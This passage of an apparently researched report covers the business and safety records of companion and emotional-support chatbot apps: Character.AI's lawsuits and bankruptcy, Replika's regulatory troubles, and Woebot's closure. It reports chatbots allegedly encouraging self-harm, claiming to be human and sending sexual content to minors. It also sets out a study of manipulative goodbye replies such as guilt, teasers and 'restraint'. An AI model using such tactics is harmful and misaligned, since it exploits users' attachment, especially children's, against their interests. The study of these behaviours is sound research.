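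The plan would also hurt Anthropic, because the waiting period would slow its work on AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz describes that work as the core of the company's business plan in the prospectus. Most of Anthropic's computers could keep serving customers during the wait. But if a fifth of the $70 billion due over the next year pays for building the next model (again, an invented share), a 90-day wait would leave about $3.5 billion of computing without its intended use. The law would mainly bind large developers, which weakens the claim that its purpose is to crush start-ups.

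Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic intends to adopt only the embedded evaluators on its own and wants the rest to apply across the industry. This condition fits both interpretations. A company that sincerely fears an arms race has good reason not to restrict itself alone. Companies that want to limit competition also need everyone to join, since any company that stays out can take their customers.

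The exact wording of the waiting period would make it clearer whom it helps. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. If only the leading company has to wait 90 days, the rival can catch up completely, so Anthropic would give up its lead by supporting the rule. If every company must wait when it reaches the same level, the rival has to stop in turn and Anthropic stays three months ahead. That version could still make AI safer, but Anthropic would give up much less by supporting it.

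## Character.AI, from venture funding to bankruptcy

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far covered their losses by raising more money, but Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, eventually could not. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion in March 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and seven weeks later the winning bid for its app was a little over $32 million.

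Users of the app talk to AI characters, including cartoon heroes, celebrities and romantic partners. Other users created many of these characters. The app was popular with children from the beginning, and several families have blamed it for a child's death or injury. The company's accounts only partly support the explanation that an unsafe product caused the bankruptcy.

### Why the founders left Google

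Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that the company did not release to the public at the time. They left and founded Character Technologies in November 2021, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The Character.AI website opened in September 2022, and the phone apps followed in May 2023.

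Shazeer was open about his reason for leaving. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an April 2023 interview in which he said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything," that a start-up could move faster, and that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can." On a podcast three months earlier, he had compared the work to alchemy, where people try something and see what happens. In another 2023 interview, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that an AI friend could come out much sooner than an AI doctor, because a friend was entertainment and could make things up.

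The comparison with a doctor makes sense for factual errors, since an invented dose might harm someone, unlike an invented detail in a pirate story. It works much less well for emotional harm, because people confide in friends, and a lonely 14-year-old may take a friend's opinion more seriously than a doctor's.

### A billion-dollar valuation without revenue

Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round for Character.AI in March 2023, when the company had no revenue and investors were betting on growth. Two months later, Character.AI began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription with faster replies and better memory. Most people used the free version, which had no ads until mid-2025, so for more than two years the company paid to answer free users' messages and earned nothing from them.

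The company did well in that respect. Kentucky's complaint cites more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of conversation a month, or roughly 100 minutes per user. It also quotes a June 2024 news report that called young people "extremely addicted" to the app.

Character.AI claimed that its platform was safe for users aged 13 and up, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). State attorneys general estimate that 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The true share may be higher, because until late 2025 the company accepted whatever birth date a user entered.

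With all this use, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024. At that rate, the whole $150 million would have lasted less than 11 months. By the summer of 2024, the company needed either another large investment or a buyer.

### The $2.7 billion deal with Google

In a license-and-hire deal, Google paid $2.7 billion, received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's technology, and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, called the deal a unique way of "acquiring" a company.

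The founders left in August 2024, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. The company announced the deal on August 2 in a blog post titled "Our Next Phase of Growth." Dupré puts the departure in September, perhaps because The Wall Street Journal reported the deal's price late that month.

Most of the money apparently went to shareholders. The Information reported at the time that the deal valued their shares at about $2.5 billion, roughly two and a half times the 2023 valuation. According to the Journal, Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. Character.AI was therefore a success for its venture investors, who received their return before the first family sued.

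The company kept its app, its users and some new funding, but it lost its founders and much of its research team. It later stopped developing its own large models and instead adapted open-weight ones, which other developers publish for anyone to use. A tenth of Google's $2.7 billion, kept in reserve, would have covered its losses for at least two and a half years at the August 2026 rate.

The deal also separated the people who had designed the product from the company that would be held responsible for it, though plaintiffs later named the founders and Google as defendants too. Google has said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

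### Safety measures and the dates of the lawsuits

Character.AI publicly called children's safety a "top priority," and Kentucky quotes that phrase against the company. The table lists Character.AI's main safety measures alongside the lawsuits and other outside pressure.

| Date | What the company said or changed | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2024 | Minimum age of 13 in the US, and a line in each chat stating that characters make things up. According to Garcia's complaint, Apple's store rated the app 12+ until about July 2024, then 17+ | Press reports about compulsive use |
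| October 2024 | Clearer disclaimers, links to crisis support, a notice after an hour of use, and less sensitive content for minors | Megan Garcia sues on October 22, the day of the announcement |
| December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers, and a promise of parental controls | Two Texas families sue on December 9, three days before the announcement |
| March 2025 | Weekly emails telling parents how long a teenager used the app and with which characters | Garcia's case is pending |
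| September 2025 | Removal of Disney's characters | Families sue in Colorado and New York, and Disney sends a cease-and-desist letter |
| October–November 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s, with new age checks | Lawsuits and state investigations continue |
| January 2026 | Settlements with several families | Kentucky sues on January 8 |

The company could not have trained a separate model for teenagers in three days, so it must have started that work before the Texas families sued. The lawsuits may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to make the changes. Still, the app had been public for two years before the company added most of these protections, and Dupré calls its approach to safety "deeply reactive."

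The app carried disclaimers that its characters were not real, but Kentucky alleges that the characters sometimes insisted they were human. The American Psychological Association has warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them.

The ban on open-ended chat was by far the largest change. Character.AI announced it on October 29, 2025, and it took effect on November 24. Under-18s could still use other features, including Stories, in which a user sets up a scene and AI characters act it out. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes are violent or explicitly romantic, and that children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date.

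In an independent test for a report broadcast on December 7, 2025, researchers for the CBS program 60 Minutes got into the app with a fake age and could click past a message offering crisis help. In October 2026, Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior that Kentucky describes. That is mildly encouraging, but it was only one reporter's attempt.

The ban is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the app was safe from age 13. Parents who let a 13-year-old use Character.AI in 2023 had relied on a judgment that the company later abandoned. Still, a company can learn from experience, and ending a popular feature for all minors was a more serious step than adding another warning.

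### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She argued that the app was a defective product, that the company had failed to warn parents, and that the conversations amounted to sexual abuse of a child.

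The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech, much as it protects films and video games with disturbing content. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed Garcia to sue over the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, and not about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

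Conway also kept Google in the case, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google contributed to the product and knew of its dangers. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death, though it was important for other families considering a lawsuit.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so neither question went any further. They admitted no liability in the public filings, and the amounts are confidential. A trial would have required Character.AI's staff to testify about what they knew. Kentucky's lawsuit then became one of the main remaining ways to obtain that evidence.

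### What Kentucky alleges

Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, sued Character Technologies and its two founders the day after news of the settlements. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first of its kind from a US state. According to WKMS (2026), Coleman said tens of thousands of Kentuckians use the app, including thousands of minors.

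The state objects to several of the company's safety claims:

- Character.AI marketed the app as harmless entertainment, a way to "connect, learn, and tell stories." The state alleges that it exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged self-injury and drug use.
- The company called safety a top priority. The state alleges that it put growth first, and that it gave parents no clear warning of what its characters might say.
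- The company announced the removal of open-ended chat for minors. The state alleges that the age checks do not work.

The first and third claims are specific enough to test. The phrase "top priority" is much vaguer, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable parent would rely on it. The company went further in its statement to 60 Minutes, which Kentucky calls deceptive, claiming it had "always prioritized safety for all users." The founder's remarks about launching as fast as possible are hard to reconcile with "always."

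Kentucky also alleges that the founders knew the technology was dangerous, but the dates in its complaint conflict. According to the complaint, Google decided against releasing LaMDA after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and Shazeer and De Freitas then left "despite that knowledge." The same complaint states that they founded their company in 2021, so they could not have known about Lemoine's claim when they left.

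Kentucky's argument about the launch is stronger. A February 2022 paper on LaMDA, which the two founders co-wrote, set out safety objectives for such models. The state alleges that when the founders opened Character.AI to the public seven months later, they had not finished the work needed to meet even the minimal objectives. The Lemoine affair had begun three months before the launch. If Kentucky can prove its allegation, it would show that the founders understood the risk in general terms, though not that they foresaw harm to a particular child.

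Many of the state's details were blacked out until Coleman filed an unredacted version on October 7, 2026. Horwitz (2026), covering it for Reuters, described several conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to hurt themselves. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children. It is unclear whether these chats involved ordinary teenagers or people testing the app's limits, and the difference matters a good deal. A handful of examples also cannot show how often this happened on a service with 20 million users.

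An email sent to Character.AI's help center in March 2025 bears more directly on what the company knew. In it, a user reported that a character had become aggressive and abusive. The email came after Character.AI had introduced its model for teenagers and seven months before it announced the ban. A single email does not show that executives knew about the problem, but it gives the state a reason to ask how many similar reports the company received and who read them.

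Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing, and has said that it prioritizes its users' safety. It declared bankruptcy five days after the filing. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company. States can usually still enforce consumer protection law, but they must generally wait with other creditors for any money. The pause doesn't normally cover other defendants, so Shazeer and De Freitas may have to defend the case even if the company has no money left.

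### What brought the company down

After the founders left, the remaining managers tried to build a business that could survive without constant investment. They introduced ads in mid-2025, a social feed for sharing scenes and characters that August, and in-app purchases in early 2026. A feed suits advertising better than private chat because it is much cheaper to run.

In October 2025 Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told CNBC that the company was on course for an annualized run rate of about $50 million by the end of the year. That is about $4.2 million a month, still much less than the company spent on computing.

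Colin Adams, the current chief executive, described Character.AI's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported on the declaration, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) listed the main figures. The monthly costs for 2026 below are averages calculated from eight-month totals.

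| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscriptions, best month ever | $2.8 million |
| All revenue, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

These figures make it possible to test three explanations for the bankruptcy.

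The ban on open-ended chat for minors must have lost the company some revenue and some teenagers who would have become adult subscribers, but it cannot explain most of the loss. Even if revenue had fallen to zero by August 2026 entirely because of the ban, adding back the company's best month ever would still leave a loss of $2.7 million to $3.7 million a month. The true effect was surely smaller, because about 90% of accounts were listed as belonging to adults, and because teenagers who stopped chatting also stopped using computing power.

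Character.AI's legal costs are harder to measure because the settlement amounts are confidential. But computing and salaries alone cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, and monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even without legal costs. According to Koebler, the company's filings acknowledge that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

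There is much stronger evidence that the business was already weak. In 2024, before the ban and nearly all of the lawsuits, the company spent about five times as much on computing as its subscriptions ever brought in. Adams wrote that Character.AI had struggled with profitability "at all times." By 2026 the company had roughly halved its computing costs by renting cheaper processors and giving up its own models, but its starting position was so bad that this was not enough.

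The company gave different audiences slightly different explanations. In its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," in that order. In a court application the next day, it put its high costs first and listed possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators as additional causes. The second explanation fits the figures better. The first may be more flattering because it makes the company look like a victim of outside forces, and it gives readers the impression that safety measures and lawsuits caused a healthy business to fail.

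The lawsuits may still have mattered in ways the monthly figures do not show. Few investors would want to cover the losses of a company facing an unknown number of further claims over dead or injured children. Employees also left because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability," which can't have helped the company raise money. The older weakness explains why Character.AI needed a rescue, and its safety record probably helps explain why nobody offered one before the bankruptcy.

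One companion app is weak evidence for Koebler's broader conclusion that the economics of AI don't work. Character.AI earned very little from each user and never had the business customers that brought Anthropic an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Its accounts are better evidence about companies whose product is long conversations that most users don't pay for.

### The sale

Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or looks for a buyer. The company warned it would shut down the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

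The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A "free and clear" sale generally leaves lawsuits with the bankrupt company, whereas the buyer in an ordinary takeover of the whole company would take them on. This makes the app worth more to a buyer but leaves people with claims against the bankrupt company less to collect from.

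Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain claims belonging to the company. It did not offer to run the app. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters and had called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive."

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13. The next day, Character.AI named it as the opening bidder for the platform and its user data, at $10 million. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

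Well before this, 40 attorneys general told the court on October 14 that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They wanted nine conditions on any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the company's 48-page model contract, although the court could still add them when it approves a sale. Later in November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to block the sale.

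The auction took place in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner for the app, with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration." Disney won its license for $20 million. The cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

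Together the two bids would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company owes, so creditors will probably not recover everything. The remaining shareholders can expect little or nothing, far less than the investors who sold their shares in 2024 received.

As of December 5, the sale still needed court approval. A hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete both deals around December 31. If the app deal failed, Immersive Holdings could buy the platform instead.

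Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale of user data. It points out that Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform open, and that people could not continue their conversations unless their accounts and chat histories were transferred. This is a fair point about adults who want to keep using the app, but it is less reassuring to those who stopped years ago without deleting their accounts.

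The company also promises that no accounts of under-18s will go to the buyer. This is a real concession to the states, and it is specific, unlike the "high safety and privacy standards" mentioned in the same announcement. But the company can fully keep this promise only if it knows which accounts belong to minors, and for most of its history it took users' word for their age. A 15-year-old who once claimed to be 21 may still count as an adult unless the newer age checks have corrected the error. The company said in October that users could delete their accounts, which may be the safest way for that 15-year-old to keep their chats out of the sale.

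## Replika and the sale of companionship

Character.AI mostly sold entertainment, while Replika, an older companion app from the San Francisco company Luka, sells care. Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika in 2017, hoping it would give lonely people a supportive friend who was always there, as Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*. Users create a companion, choose its role (friend, mentor, romantic partner or therapist) and talk to it by text or voice.

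Luka's main safety claims concern the app's effects on users, which are hard to prove. The company presents Replika as a way to improve mood, reduce anxiety, cope with stress and even find love, according to a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*). Chow reported that Luka also boasts in its ads that users forget they are talking to an AI. Forgetting this may make the app more comforting, but it may also make it harder to give up.

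### What users pay for

Replika has free and paid versions, and Luka told the Garante that romantic content was behind the paywall. According to a complaint that Chow describes, a companion may send a blurred "romantic" image, and tapping it brings up an offer to buy the premium version. The complaint also alleges that companions suggest upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation, when users are probably least inclined to think about money.

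Because Replika shows no ads, Luka needs users to become attached enough to subscribe and keep renewing. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika companions gave users presents and started conversations about confessing love, and some users became attached within two weeks.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

Romance was already part of Replika's business in 2020, when the app ran on OpenAI's technology. Artem Rodichev, then its head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic.

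Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies." This worried some of Adler's colleagues, because OpenAI had not trained its model to provide therapy. Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher who had tested the model, was among those who thought it was risky to keep supplying it to Replika. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

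The argument from freedom is strongest for people who can easily do without the app, and the users' posts suggested that some could not. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though it is not publicly clear which of them ended the arrangement. OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content kept OpenAI out of the problem but did not solve it for Replika's users, because Luka continued with other models. Luka later told the Garante that it had designed its own models.

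### The Italian order and the removal of erotic role-play

On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. The regulator was mainly worried about children. It found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who said they were minors. Luka replied that the app already had an age gate and that all adult content was behind a paywall. The Garante rejected this and concluded that there had been no age checks.

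That month Luka also removed erotic role-play, in which a user and a companion act out sexual scenes in text. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users described something like grief. An earlier study that De Freitas led, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), examined the reaction in terms of "identity discontinuity," the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. This helps explain why users took the change so hard, since a companion that keeps its name and face but suddenly refuses affection can feel like a partner who has turned cold.

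By March 31 Luka had restored sexual conversations, but only for people who had been active users on February 1. This was considerate toward users who were already attached, and it helped Luka keep paying customers. But it did not fit the regulator's concern well, because Luka had put its new age gate on the registration pages. The people who regained access had joined before the gate existed, and could have included teenagers who had paid.

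Luka later proposed offering users in Italy a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. It argued that asking for a payment card would serve as a further age check, which also gave it a safety reason to charge for romantic content. A card is better evidence of age than a typed birth date, though some teenagers have one.

A new price distressed users in 2020, and a change made in the name of safety had a similar effect in 2023. The evidence for both episodes comes from what users said about themselves, often in public, so it cannot show how many people suffered or for how long. Nor does it show that Luka should have left children exposed to sexual content. But a company that has encouraged people to depend on a companion owes them some care when it changes that companion. It could, for example, give notice or let existing users keep a feature while it checks their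 ages.

### The Italian fine

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop rejected minors from immediately trying another birth date. In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine (about $5.6 million) in a press release titled *AI*. It fined Luka because, as of February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks.

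The regulator also found that the newer age checks were easy to defeat:

- After signing up with a false birth date, a child could enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- A child could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and using another email address.
- The app reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

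Luka answered the regulator's questions in 2023 but filed no defense after receiving formal notice of the alleged violations in 2024. It did not immediately respond to Reuters about the fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

The Garante still lists an appeal against the decision as pending, and it might succeed. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld OpenAI's appeal against a different decision by the same regulator, according to a notice on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante has also opened a second investigation of Luka, about the data it uses to train its model. The case is about privacy and age checks, so none of this tests whether Replika improves anyone's mood.

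### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive practices, to investigate Luka. The groups allege that its ads promise therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstate research and use testimonials from invented users, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025). They also allege that some testimonials used real people's social media handles. Adam Billen of Encode said Replika promises users an "always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist."

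The groups also argue that Replika's human-like design makes people emotionally dependent. This will probably be harder to prove than the advertising claims, because whether a testimonial came from a real customer is a question of fact, while the FTC would have to judge when a warm manner becomes manipulative. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become head of the FTC, had argued in an earlier case that regulators should not create "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses."

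Replika did not respond to several requests for comment from TIME, Chow's magazine. In 2024 Kuyda had answered earlier criticism of the app by saying that "you just can't account for every single possible thing that people say." That is a fair point about conversations, but it doesn't excuse misleading ads, which a company can check before publishing.

The FTC does not have to act on such a complaint, and there is no public sign that it has acted against Luka. In September 2025 it ordered several companies with companion products to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm (FTC, 2025). The published copy of the order leaves the recipient's name blank, so it does not show whether Luka received one.

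### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Most evidence about manipulative design comes from users' complaints, but De Freitas and colleagues tested one form of it systematically. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in very long conversations. A company's software can therefore often detect when its most engaged users are about to leave.

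The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a goodbye from a preset list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two researchers independently judged which replies were manipulative and agreed in nearly every case.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Showed ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes |
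| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No |

Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares," yet nearly a third of its replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative. The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. Advertising does not explain the differences very well. The two apps with the highest rates showed ads, but so did Chai, which had a lower rate than Replika or Character.AI.

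De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Participants received at random either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to quit using it.

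| Type of reply | Example from the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
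| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The neutral reply in the second experiment was slightly cooler: "Okay. That's all for now."

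All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The study's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but from a very low baseline. People sent an average of about a quarter of a message after a neutral goodbye, compared with 3.6 after the promise of "one more thing." That promise kept them for an extra 82 seconds, which is little time in one conversation but could add up if it happened every day.

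The teaser kept people chatting out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while the harsher replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." In a third experiment, the teaser worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

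These participants had just met Jessie, and the researchers had told them to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying. Guilt had no measurable effect on how long they stayed, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

Clinging and restraint made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The teaser, which was the most effective tactic, caused no measurable increase in any of these. A company that A/B tested all five replies and tracked both usage and cancellations would probably drop the crude ones and keep the teaser, so customer anger is a poor safeguard against it.

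### Why Flourish matters

Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulative replies is very likely below 2%. A companion app can evidently be built to let users leave without manipulating them.

It is less clear that a company can do this and still make money. Flourish had no premium add-ons when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, so it had less to gain from keeping users. But Chai sold premium features and showed ads, and its rate was still less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, so commercial apps apparently have a good deal of choice.

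The study does not show that anyone at these companies wrote the manipulative replies or asked for them. Luka told the Garante that it improves its model with users' reactions to messages, such as "love" and "funny," and their ratings of conversations. Training on this feedback could accidentally favor clingy replies, much as thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering. But the companies can cheaply run the same test on their own apps, and if they know about the replies and leave them in place, they are choosing to keep them.

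### What smaller developers do

Smaller developers have fewer reasons to be careful, because they have less reputation to lose and attract less attention from regulators. After Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors, some of them sought its former users. Dennis Colley, who runs an app called HereHaven, said "You'd be stupid not to," according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Colley said the app's core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

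Noé Campo built another app, Seewa AI, in three weeks. It had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. At its lower price of $12.49, that revenue would come from about eight subscribers, or 2% of users. Campo therefore tries to "restrict as much free usage as possible." Users get 10 free messages a day, and they can design a companion in detail before finding out that they must pay to create it. If they stop writing for several days, an automated system sends an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

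Seewa AI also tells users that their conversations are encrypted and private, but Campo can read all of them and showed a reporter how.

Minh Luong, who built an app called OpenCharacter and later sold it, said that "all the incentives are there" to make people spend more time. The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, thought stronger age checks would drive users away.

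These are only four developers, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually frank. Their accounts still point to a problem for regulators. If rules bind only the large apps, some teenagers will move to small ones with weaker protections. This suggests that the rules should cover small apps too. Regulating the large apps is still worthwhile, because many teenagers will not bother to switch.

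### Loneliness and the evidence of harm

Companion apps probably do help some people, at least for a while. De Freitas, who led the research on goodbyes, also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one part, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The study attributed the relief from loneliness to feeling heard. Both findings can be true, since a companion can comfort someone during a conversation and then make it hard to end.

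JCOTS reviews other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety, but these were small and lasted only days or weeks. It also cites a survey in which nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills from those chats in real relationships. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, however, flattery from a chatbot made later conversations with humans feel like more effort, and the participants who received it were less satisfied with their social lives.

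The commission's August 2026 report found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. This does not contradict the research on goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a design feature can make people stay longer and become angry, but they did not measure whether it makes anyone lonelier or more dependent over time. A long randomized trial of different goodbyes could test that. Companies already have the A/B testing systems to run one, but most outside researchers do not.

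JCOTS nevertheless recommended legislation. It argued that some users have suffered extreme harm, that voluntary promises did little to fix social media, and that companies hold much of the information needed to settle the question. It acknowledged that untested laws also carry risks. Sudden restrictions can badly hurt users, as they did at Replika in 2023.

The commission's principle of regulating design features rather than content would reduce that risk. A rule against manipulative goodbyes, for example, would let users keep their companions and have the same conversations as before, while making it easier to stop.

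## Woebot, Pi and Ash, chatbots sold as emotional support

Replika's maker sells a relationship and advertises better mood as one of its benefits, whereas Woebot, Pi and Ash were built mainly for emotional support. Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025, the leaders of Pi's maker left for Microsoft in 2024, and Ash's maker has blocked it in Illinois and withdrawn it from the United Kingdom. Many people get emotional support from general-purpose chatbots instead. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) had 354 participants, all of whom used generative AI for emotional support, and 74.3% of them used ChatGPT.

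One explanation is that careful products lose to general chatbots because being careful costs money and slows growth. This explanation fits Woebot fairly well, Ash in part, and Pi hardly at all.

### Woebot and the cost of approval

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched Woebot in 2017 with a team of psychologists and AI experts at Stanford. It guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. TIME reported that about 1.5 million people had used it by 2023 and that the company had raised $123.5 million. The app was free for individuals, and the company worked with health care organizations and businesses.

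Every message Woebot sent came from a bank that conversation designers and mental health experts had approved in advance, as Harvard's *Woebot* explains. Reviewers could therefore read everything the chatbot might say, which is impossible with ChatGPT. But scripted conversations get dull. Users in several studies of CBT chatbots complained of repetitiveness, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

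In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a Woebot program for postpartum depression its Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product as a treatment. Woebot Health claimed that its chatbot formed a bond with users comparable to a human therapist's, but stated in small print that its products were "not evaluated, cleared, or approved by the FDA." Both statements appear in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*.

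In April 2025, Woebot Health told users that its app would close on June 30, HLTH reported in *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Darcy later blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), a newsletter from the health news site STAT. The company had this problem before it tried to add generative AI. Adding it was also difficult because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models. Darcy kept nine people to work on a new product that would avoid the FDA altogether.

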